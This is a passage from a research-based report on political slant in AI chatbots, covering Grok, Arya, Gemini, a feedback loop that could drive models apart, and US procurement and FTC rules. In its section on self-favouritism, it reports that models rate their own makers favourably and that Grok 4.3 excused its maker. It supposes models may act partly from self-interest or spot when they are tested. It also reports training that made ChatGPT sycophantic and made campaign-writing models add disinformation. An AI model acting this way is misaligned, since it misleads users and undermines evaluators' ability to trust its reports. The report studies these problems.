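The Post found half of the answers exclusively left-leaning, but it used a different task and tested at a later date. Gab may have taught Arya which option to tick without changing the arguments it produces when it writes. Or part of Arya's conservatism may come from a system prompt, which the Post's own instructions could have overridden. Brookings attributes the conservatism to fine-tuning, but neither Brookings nor The Decoder names the model Gab started from. Without a test of that model, nobody can tell how far Gab moved it or how much of the left lean Arya inherited from it.

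Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, relies on Perplexity's search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except which outlets it cites. Brookings found that the chatbot drew on a handful of conservative sources for every question, yet still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Grok's election picks suggest that conservative sources can have more influence than this. The difference may be that a voter guide directly addresses whom to vote for, while many of Truth Search's citations had little to do with the question it was asked.

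### Why is partial success so common?

Rozado's RightWingGPT showed that it is technically possible to build a consistently conservative chatbot. It is harder to build one that is also reliable, accurate and presentable to the public.

Shared training text is the best-supported explanation for the lean that remains. The pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left and closely resembled one another, so a model trained on similar text will probably start with a similar lean. The Decoder suggests that xAI may also have trained Grok on other chatbots' answers, which would pass on their politics more directly, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

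Grok's uneven slant needs another explanation. The Decoder takes Grok's right-leaning answer on transgender rights in the Post's test as a sign that someone intervened on particular topics. Musk's promise to fix an "idiotic response" by the next morning shows how that could happen. If a company corrects the answers its owner complains about, the rest may stay as pretraining left them. But Timoneda found that Grok also leaned against Catalan independence, as Spanish conservatives do, so its conservatism isn't confined to Musk's best-known causes.

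Accuracy also limits how far right a chatbot can lean. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions contradict the scientific consensus, so a chatbot could adopt them only by getting facts wrong. This may be why Grok normally accepts the consensus on climate change, although it makes concessions to users who doubt it. Accuracy can't explain left-leaning answers about the death penalty or taxes, because those answers depend mostly on values.

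Arya's more immediate problem may be quality. The competition claim assumes an equally capable rival. Arya misspells "Strongly agree", so it probably isn't one, even for users who agree with its slant.

### Gemini's two-sided answers

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always gave both sides in the Post's test. A Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company designs Gemini not to favour any ideology. This approach could appeal to people with opposing politics, and it doesn't require Google to decide what conservatives want to hear.

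The approach seems to work fairly consistently for single answers, but presenting both sides at first doesn't guarantee that a conversation will stay balanced. In Hall's 2025 study, described in *AI's Political Architecture*, an earlier Gemini was the only major model that Americans didn't rate as noticeably left-leaning. But Gemini still pushed people towards the centre-left in the Financial Times simulation, and it came last in Vetto's test of neutrality in long conversations.

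When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a smaller political slant. It said that leading models had leaned left and that Llama 4's lean was "comparable to Grok", according to The New Republic. Meta made that comparison before the July changes to Grok, so it wasn't much evidence of a move to the right.

### Do chatbots protect the companies that make them?

A company can also slant its chatbot in its own favour. Finke and Casper tested this with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They used 25 kinds of prompt to ask 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

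Grok might rate every company favourably, or stories about xAI might be less damaging than the others. The researchers therefore measured how much more favourably a company's models rated their own maker than these two differences would predict. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, suppose Grok and its rivals all average 0.40 on stories about other companies. If the rivals also average 0.40 on stories about xAI but Grok averages 0.55, Grok's partiality is 0.15.

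| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

Only the first four of the seven results are statistically significant. One story described Grok looking up Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When asked how to respond to this, Grok 4.3 advised "No changes needed" and praised xAI's transparency. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, and most of the partiality they measured was subtler.

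Companies may train their models to protect the company, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including employees' writing in the training data. The researchers also think a model might develop the tendency by itself, because its maker's reputation affects its own future. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes. At all four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial. That could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

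Competition is a better remedy for Grok's bias toward xAI than for party slant, because rival chatbots are less likely to share that bias. OpenAI has no obvious reason to train its models to protect xAI. Users can avoid the bias by asking a rival's chatbot about Grok's failures, but they would have to suspect it first, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect it.

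## Can competition push models further apart?

Competition could push models further apart if Democrats and Republicans chose different chatbots and each company trained its chatbot on its own users' feedback. Small open-weight models diverge when researchers train them on feedback from opposite parties, and in simulations the gap can then widen by itself. No direct evidence yet shows that commercial chatbots are diverging in this way. Whether such divergence would be harmful is disputed, because a user who can choose among chatbots with opposite slants may be better off than one whose chatbots all lean the same way.

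### A loop between users and models

The competition claim treats each model's slant as fixed while users move between models. Törnberg and colleagues let the slant change as well. In their account, published in September 2026, partisans prefer different models and each model learns from its users, so the models grow more different and partisans have more reason to choose different ones. The researchers call this process, which no company has to intend, the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

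The loop works only if three things are true. Politics must affect which model people choose, and the choice experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on suggests it does. Feedback must have a lasting effect on a model's answers, including its answers to questions that users never rated. Users must also notice the resulting differences and choose accordingly.

Companies sometimes train models on their users' ratings. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI later concluded that this may have helped make the model sycophantic. So user feedback can change a commercial model, but in this case it seems to have taught the model to agree with whoever was asking rather than to favour one party.

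### Training copies on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by training two copies each of three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. One copy of each learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse.

The audiences were simulated. The researchers picked the 500 OpinionQA survey questions in their training set on which the parties differed most, and the model wrote eight candidate answers to each. Fifty simulated users then each marked one answer that gave their party's most popular option as best and one that gave its least popular option as worst. The researchers used these pairs to train the copies with DPO and LoRA.

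The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 divisive questions that hadn't appeared in training. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen gave different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions, compared with 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS and 12.1 percent for Mistral. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, for each model.

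The consistent direction is better evidence than the percentages. Random choices in training can also make two copies disagree, and the main experiment didn't train two copies for the same audience to measure this effect. The percentages also depend heavily on the training settings. When the researchers went through the data once instead of twice and made smaller adjustments, Qwen's copies disagreed on only 3.1 percent of the 160 questions and Mistral's on 3.8 percent, or about five and six questions respectively.

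In a stricter test, models were trained without one of four subjects (foreign policy, government and the media, economics and welfare, or culture and immigration) and then asked only about that subject. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 39.8 percent of the questions with one style of prompt and 33.7 percent with another. They also kept most of their partisan gap, from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths, depending on the prompt.

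The other two models were less consistent. Mistral's copies moved reliably in the expected directions mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies disagreed with each other, but often not along party lines. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so its results mean little for any of the models. Still, a company can't assume that partisan feedback on one subject will affect only the model's answers on that subject. Other researchers found similar spillovers when they retrained models deliberately.

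### More feedback and shared feedback

Models can grow further apart even if nobody's opinions change. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues kept the same questions and 90/10 audiences and increased only the number of simulated users who rated each question. The copies disagreed on 20.6 percent of unseen questions with 10 users, 26.9 percent with 20, and 32.9 percent with 50.

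Pooling had the opposite effect. The researchers replaced part of each partisan audience with people drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Unseen questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Even 25 percent pooling removed a third of the disagreement. In the last row, both copies learned from random samples of the same population, so 3.8 percent is a rough estimate of how much they would disagree by chance. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat, but the steady decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

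A company with enough users from both parties can easily balance their feedback. If Republicans mostly use one company's chatbot and Democrats another's, the companies would have to share data or agree on a common reference set to do the same. Törnberg and colleagues doubt they would do this voluntarily, since user data is valuable and each company wants to please the users it has.

Pooling also doesn't make a model neutral. It moves every model towards the average opinion of the people in the pool, so somebody has to decide whom to include and how much to protect minority views. A pool of Americans could remove a slant towards one party while keeping any prejudice about a foreign country that both parties share.

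### Simulating the loop

The training experiments cover only one turn of the loop. To see what happens over many turns, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models that start close to the political centre. Users tend to choose models near their own position, following the formula behind the earlier worked example. After each round of choices, every model moves according to this rule:

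z(t+1) = z(t) + η(f − z(t)) − λz(t)

- z(t) is the model's political position at step t, from −1 (left) to 1 (right).
- f is the average position expressed in the feedback from the model's own users.
- η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback.
- λ is how strongly training pulls the model back to a neutral position at 0.

Suppose a model is slightly right of centre at 0.05 and its users' feedback averages 0.20. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, its next position is

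0.05 + 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.05) − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.0075 − 0.0005 = 0.057

The feedback moved the model outwards by 0.0075, and the pull towards neutrality took back 0.0005. A right-leaning model moves further right whenever the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

f > (1 + λ/η) × z

With these values, a model moves outwards only if its users' feedback averages more than 1.2 times the model's own position. The model at 0.05 moves outwards if the average is above 0.06, and drifts back to the centre if it is below.

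Whether users are that partisan depends on α, which measures how much they care about a model's politics. In a simplified version of the simulation, two models start at −0.05 and 0.05, with half the users at −0.4 and half at 0.4. If α is 4, about 60 percent of right-leaning users choose the right-leaning model, its feedback averages 0.08, and the models move apart. If α is 2, only 55 percent choose it, its feedback averages 0.04, and the models move together. The models start to move apart when α is above about 3.

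The experiment on choice is consistent with any α from about 1 to 4, so we can't use it to determine which side of the line real users are on. The full simulations led to the same conclusion. They use an α of 4 by default, which is near the top of that range, so their graphs of models moving apart show a case fairly favourable to the spiral.

The models eventually stop moving apart. In the simplified version with an α of 4, they would settle at about −0.26 and 0.26, with nearly nine in ten right-leaning users using the right-leaning model. Developers can also stop the process by making training more cautious. If λ rises from 0.01 to 0.05, feedback has to average more than twice a model's position to push it further out, and the two models drift back together even with an α of 4.

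Törnberg and colleagues tested whether the models diverged because they learned from separate audiences. Most of the divergence disappeared when they let users choose as usual but shuffled the feedback among the models, and divergence increased when they gave users a habit of returning to the same model. A model's first position predicted its last one almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, so a chatbot could become the conservative one mainly because it happened to start slightly to the right of its rivals.

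### How much of this applies to real chatbots?

Real audiences are probably much less divided than those in the training experiment. The experiment on choice suggests a split of about 60/40 at most. On the simulation's scale, the average member of a 60/40 audience is at 0.08, compared with 0.32 for a 90/10 audience, so the pressure on the model would be a quarter as strong. Törnberg and colleagues chose the extreme 90/10 split to make any effect visible and don't present it as an estimate of the market.

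The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. Every simulated Democrat prefers the answer that is most popular among Democrats, while real Democrats often disagree with one another. The simulated users rate only answers to divisive political questions, but a real company's feedback would mostly concern things like code and homework.

Nobody has directly tested the last step in the loop. No study has asked people to choose between the two trained copies, so we don't know whether users would notice the differences or switch because of them. This may be the weakest step, since there is little evidence that people notice a slant in normal chatbot use.

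The neutral position at 0 is another assumption. Existing models share training text that leans left, so λ may represent a pull towards a point left of centre. Two chatbots could then move apart while both stayed to the left of the average voter. Grok has moved away from its rivals since 2025, but xAI changed it deliberately, so its move isn't evidence for the spiral.

### Services that learn only from their own users

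The idea that users and models shape each other is older than the research on political slant. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of people who divide their time among several services, such as music apps. People gradually spend more time with the services that work best for them, and each service retrains on its current users. Dean and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such processes, the outcomes that survive small disturbances are those where each group uses a single service.

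They consider this mostly good news because several specialised services can make fewer errors in total than one service that tries to suit everybody, and adding more services reduces errors further. That is easy to accept for music, where a recommendation is good if the listener likes it, but in politics a lower "error" could just mean that each party hears more of what it already approves of.

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a service fits its loyal users perfectly but performs arbitrarily badly for everyone else. In the paper's theory, users stick with one service out of fixed loyalty for some share of their choices and otherwise pick the service that performs best for them. This can happen when loyalty decides at least half of the choices, even if a single model could have served the whole population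 well. The service gets no data from the people it serves badly, because they choose other services, so it can't learn to serve them better.

Narang and colleagues propose that each service train partly on its rivals' answers. They prove that this limits the damage if the rivals are good enough sources, for example if one is a known market leader. In their experiments with film ratings, census data and product reviews, it closed much of the gap. These were simple prediction tasks, not conversations, but AI companies already do something similar when they distil one model into another. That may help keep chatbots alike, but it would also pass on any slant the rivals share.

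### When several slanted models are better than one

Differences between models can also help users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do almost as well with several biased models as with one that shares the user's aims exactly. The main condition is that some weighted average of the developers' aims is close to the user's own (in mathematical terms, the user's aims lie near the convex hull of the developers' aims). This can be true even if no single developer's aims are close to the user's.

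Suppose a voter asks for advice on a ballot measure to raise the minimum wage. Voting the way that best serves her own interests and values is worth 0.6 to her, and voting the other way is worth nothing. She doesn't know which vote that is, but the chatbots have the relevant facts. The chatbots' developers both want her to vote well, but one gets an extra 0.2 if she votes yes, and the other gets an extra 0.2 if she votes no.

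Whatever she does, exactly one developer gets the extra 0.2, so the average of the two developers' payoffs is always her own payoff plus 0.1. Their biases cancel out, and her aims lie within the convex hull of theirs.

In one version of the theory, the voter tries both chatbots and then uses the one that serves her better. In a stable situation, she must already be doing as well as she would with honest advice. To see why, suppose both chatbots give her misleading advice that leaves her worse off. Either developer could win her by switching to completely honest advice. Because the situation is stable, neither would gain from switching, so the developers' average payoff wouldn't rise. But that average equals her payoff plus 0.1, so her payoff wouldn't rise either, which contradicts the assumption that the misleading advice left her worse off.

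If the best weighted average differs from the user's aims by up to ε, the theorem guarantees her at least

the payoff from a perfectly aligned model − 2ε

The error counts twice because it can make her current payoff look better than it is and the payoff from honest advice look worse.

This guarantee is weaker when all the developers lean the same way. Suppose there are two developers who both want a yes vote, and one gets an extra 0.2 from it and the other an extra 0.1. No average of their aims removes the bias. The closest match to the voter's aims is the milder developer alone, which differs by 0.05 after adjusting for a constant. The voter could then lose up to 0.1 of the 0.6 at stake. Adding a developer that wanted a no vote would help, but even ten more with the same bias wouldn't.

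The condition is therefore harder to meet on American party politics, where most chatbots lean left, than on a subject like Taiwan.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on OpinionQA with answers from nine older language models. For each of 50 people per survey, they looked for the weighted combination of models that best matched the person's answers, then checked it on questions they had held back. The best combination matched people more closely than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match. This is encouraging, but even the best combination may not match a person closely, and the opinions a model expresses may differ from what its developer wants users to do.

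The theorem also assumes that the user knows how well each chatbot would serve her and draws the right conclusions from its advice, and the theory includes only one kind of user. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They matter especially in politics, because a voter may never find out whether a vote served her interests. And if she wants a chatbot to agree with her, one that shares her aims perfectly will do so.

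The divergence that worries Törnberg and colleagues would make the convex-hull condition easier to meet, because more people fall between models that are further apart. As with slanted newspapers, the variety would help people who compare several models, but not those who look for one that agrees with them.

### Competing for an audience's approval

Competition may also change how models argue, even when they all compete for the same people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open-weight models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For the election task, a model read a real candidate's biography and wrote campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different invented personalities, chose between pairs of statements. The model then trained on the winning statements and, in one version of the method, on the voters'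 reasons as well. That version had these results:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained version | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Statements with populist rhetoric | from 26.7% to 29.9% | from 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Statements with disinformation | from 5.7% to 7.2% | from 5.1% to 6.4% |

In one example, the model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training, and afterward described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

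The changes are small in absolute terms, and the paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. The summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populism, but the gain comes from Llama and both increases come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that condition. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters defined by age, income and similar traits, populism rose again but disinformation did not change on average, so the finding on populism is more reliable.

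The researchers tested the results with real people only for sales pitches, so we don't know whether the trained models' campaign statements would win real votes. Voters who recognize invented facts might turn against the candidate. The models were also writing openly partisan material for a candidate, not answering users' questions. Still, a company that rewarded a chatbot for pleasing one party's supporters could make it more hostile to the other party without changing its policy positions.

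### The pull of the default answer

A chatbot can spread its slant even if its users disagree with it and know how to correct it. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, consider a journalist who uses an AI to write an article faster. She can steer it towards her own political position with detailed instructions and edits, but this takes time. In simplified form, the article's expected position is

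article = w × (her position) + (1 − w) × (the AI's default)

The weight w rises with the effort she puts in. If she is at 0.6, the default is at −0.2 and w is one-half, the article will be at 0.2. With more effort she might raise w to three-quarters, which would move the article to 0.4. Matching her position exactly would take unlimited effort, so she stops when a further improvement isn't worth the effort.

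People whose views are close to the model's default accept it. Those further away put some effort into correcting it, and those furthest away may write the article themselves. Writing changes most for people in between, whose views are just close enough to the default that correcting it doesn't seem worthwhile.

In this model, the average bias in what people write is never larger than the AI's own bias. The average bias almost disappears when steering the AI is very easy or when people can easily do the work themselves. When both are very hard, nearly all the AI's bias passes into what people write. A chatbot that lets users set their preferences once and remembers them should therefore spread less of its own slant than a tool that completes sentences with a single click.

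A small bias is also hard to detect from users' satisfaction. Moving the default slightly to the left helps almost as many people as it hurts. Suppose everyone accepts the default and dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between a person's position and the text. If people's positions have a variance of 1, the average dissatisfaction is

1 + (bias)²

A bias of 0.1 raises this by only 1 percent, from 1 to 1.01, even though it shifts every text by 0.1. An unbiased rival would have almost no advantage, so competition does little to correct a small slant, even when users dislike it.

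Castro and colleagues also consider what happens when each new AI is trained on texts that people wrote with the previous one. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual people's views can be, all the texts eventually converge on the default. People who keep writing without the AI prevent this. So training on users' texts can make political writing more alike, the opposite of the spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe.

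The difference arises partly because Castro and colleagues include only one AI. With several, people could save effort by picking the chatbot whose default is closest to their own views. Conservatives' writing might then converge on one default and liberals' on another, with less variety within each party and a wider gap between them. Neither study combines the two processes, so this remains a guess.

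## How do government rules affect the slants on offer?

American rules have had no clear effect so far on the slants that chatbots offer. The rules in force cover only the models that federal agencies buy, and a supplier can satisfy most of them by handing over documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a broader measure that would treat a company as deceiving its customers if it secretly steers its chatbot towards an ideology. None of these measures stops people from downloading and retraining open weights, but a draft contract clause would bar Chinese models and their derivatives from much federal work.

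| Measure | Whom it binds | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | In force |
| Guidance to agencies, December 2025 | The same | In force until December 2027, unless the White House extends it |
| Draft clause for federal contracts, March 2026 | Contractors and the AI companies that supply them | Postponed in March 2026 |
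| FTC proposal, July 2026 | Companies that market AI systems | Comments closed on 31 July 2026, with no sign of a final version |

### Rules for federal buyers

The executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model's answers to factual questions must be truthful and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The model must also be politically neutral, meaning its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Under the Federal Register text, a supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

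The neutrality principle covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally. It doesn't cover a lean that a model absorbed from its training text, which is the best-supported cause of the left lean that audits find. The principle also makes an exception for visible judgments, and suppliers can make judgments visible by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Gab could therefore argue that its openly conservative model, Arya, is neutral enough to sell to the government.

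*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. They must ask every supplier of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its training data, guides for users and a channel for complaints. If an agency thinks it needs more, it can also ask about the system prompt, tests for bias, training that took place abroad, and changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including China's and Colorado's.

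OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, much like the audit Anthropic had published a month earlier. Suppliers run these tests themselves. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for allowing this and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because scores depend heavily on the test, and a supplier can choose one that favours its own model.

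### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply an old law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, to chatbots. The law prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC reasons that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, to give the most accurate answers they can. In its view, a company therefore misleads users if it trains its model towards some other goal without telling them, even to comply with a state law.

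The FTC excludes hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because the technology is imperfect. A company can also protect itself through disclosure, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal. In August, CyberScoop reported that the proposal had drawn opposition from all sides of the political spectrum, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (2026) that even a final policy statement would lack the force of law. It would announce how the FTC interprets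 Section 5, but the agency would still have to persuade a court.

### Should officials judge a chatbot's slant?

The best argument for the proposal is that people can't choose among slants unless they know about them. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, supports parts of the proposal for this reason, arguing that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue goals they wouldn't expect. But a vague notice would probably achieve little, since the general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had almost no effect.

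Critics mainly object that officials would decide what counts as ideological. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite a footnote in which the FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The FTC's own examples of steering include correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "equity", both left-wing causes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that this treats one side of a political dispute as wrong. They add that a future commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

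The three groups also say there is no unaltered, neutral model for a company to depart from, because developers always have to choose which answers to reward in post-training. But a company could still hide a further choice, such as training its chatbot to favour one party. The FTC could find evidence of this in the company's training instructions without deciding what a neutral answer would be.

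Much of the dispute concerns the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The Court said that the government has no business deciding how private speech should be balanced. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies. He considers their choices of training data, goals and guardrails editorial decisions, like those of a newspaper editor.

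Barthold puts even more weight on the rights of readers. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance under which a bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. A seller liable for every book in the shop would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold expects that pressure on AI companies will restrict what their users can read in the same way.

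Courts haven't settled whether this covers chatbots. In a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida doubted that chatbot output is speech, and the parties later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was wrong and disagrees with Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that protection may depend on a human making the expressive choice.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Szóka and colleagues counter that nobody can judge a claim of objectivity without judging the model's answers. In 2004 the FTC's chairman gave much the same reason for refusing to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The objection is strong for vague promises like that slogan, but weaker for promises an investigator can check, such as a claim that a model's system prompt doesn't mention any political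 party.

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Even the three groups accept that the executive order may well be lawful for models the government buys. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, disagrees. In letters that Senator Markey's office (2025) published on the day of the order, he told AI companies that using federal purchasing to pressure them into adopting political views was "patently unconstitutional." Many of these companies have federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars. If they sell much the same model to everyone, terms meant for agencies could also change what the public gets.

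As an alternative to the FTC's plan, the three groups suggest requiring companies to disclose plain facts, such as a model's system prompt. The prompt already exists, so publishing it wouldn't force a company to admit to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts. Such a requirement would have exposed xAI's instructions to Grok about media bias, for example, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that pretraining or post-training had left in the weights.

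### Are makers of derivative models covered?

These rules mostly don't apply to an individual who fine-tunes a model and gives away the weights. OMB doesn't require agencies to apply its guidance to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but it tells them to check such models against the two principles before use. The guidance applies when a company sells an agency a derivative model, and the agency may then ask what fine-tuning, filters and system prompts the company has added.

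The FTC's proposal is aimed at companies that market AI systems, so a free hobby release seems an unlikely target. A business that fine-tunes a leading model for its customers could face enforcement even if it can't control many features of the original, according to Arnold & Porter. Makers who advertise their changes to a model, as Perplexity and Hartford do, should be fairly safe. But people who use such a model inside another company's product won't see the maker's description, so that company might need its own notice.

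It is less clear how the proposal would apply to a company that leaves a slanted model unchanged. The FTC is concerned with intentional steering, but an American business that builds a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen passes on a slant it didn't create. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asks the FTC in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) to cover undisclosed influence from hostile governments too. Under the think tank's recommendation, chatbots would have to label answers that rely heavily on those governments' media.

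Such labels could work when a chatbot cites a web page, but they would be much harder to apply to what a model learned in pretraining. Waight and colleagues found that state media text often reaches training data through other websites. A model also contains no record of which documents shaped an answer.

### Chinese models in federal work

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole federal government, published a draft clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The clause would also ban AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", as quoted by an industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026). According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026),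 the clause would cover both the AI contractors use in their work and the AI they provide to the government. The coalition wants an exemption for incidental uses, such as AI built into ordinary commercial software.

Under that wording, retraining a Chinese model probably wouldn't exempt it from the ban. American companies released R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, but both are retrained versions of DeepSeek's R1. The ban would also exclude models from the French company Mistral. A rule based on origin is a crude way to control slant, because it would allow an American model with a strong partisan slant and exclude a Chinese one that only writes code.

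GSA left the clause out of its planned contract update and extended the comment period to 3 April. It said it would consider the clause for the next update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In November, the House committee chairs who reported on American companies' use of Chinese models also recommended barring those models from federal contract work and building up American open models.

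Neither proposal would remove any weights from the internet, so private users could still download and modify Qwen. A ban on private downloads would be much harder to defend in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient sent back a card asking for it. Barthold cites that case to support a right to receive information, and opponents of a download ban could do the same.

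The limits would affect users mainly through the companies that retrain models for them. A company with federal customers may prefer to use one model for all its work, so it would have little reason to pay for removing censorship from a Chinese one. Because so many derivatives start from Chinese models, users could have fewer well-tested alternatives to the originals. But federal demand could also encourage companies to release better American open models. Until those are as capable, anyone modifying a model would have to choose between the most capable Chinese weights and American ones that are easier to sell to the government.

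### Has measured slant changed?

There is no good evidence that the rules have changed measured slant. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would put the same questions to models from before and after the rules and compare developers that sell to the government with those that don't.

The improvements companies report have plausible causes other than the government's rules. Anthropic's scores for even-handedness have risen since OMB issued its guidance, but the company had begun training its models to hide any partisan leaning in early 2024. OpenAI reported its reduction in bias two months before the guidance. When the guidance came out, Free Systems observed that companies were already working towards neutral defaults. Grok began moving to the right before Trump signed the order, and Musk had his own reasons for wanting that shift.

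Outside tests since the agencies' March 2026 deadline, including the Post's in June and Convovo's in October, have found strong slants. Those two tests pushed the models towards one-sided answers, but the results are hard to reconcile with the rules having had a large effect on the models themselves.

The rules could have had an effect that doesn't show up in public audits. A supplier can use a different system prompt for an agency than for its public app, and OMB lists customisable instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about. Federal employees may therefore get more neutral answers than the public does from the same weights.
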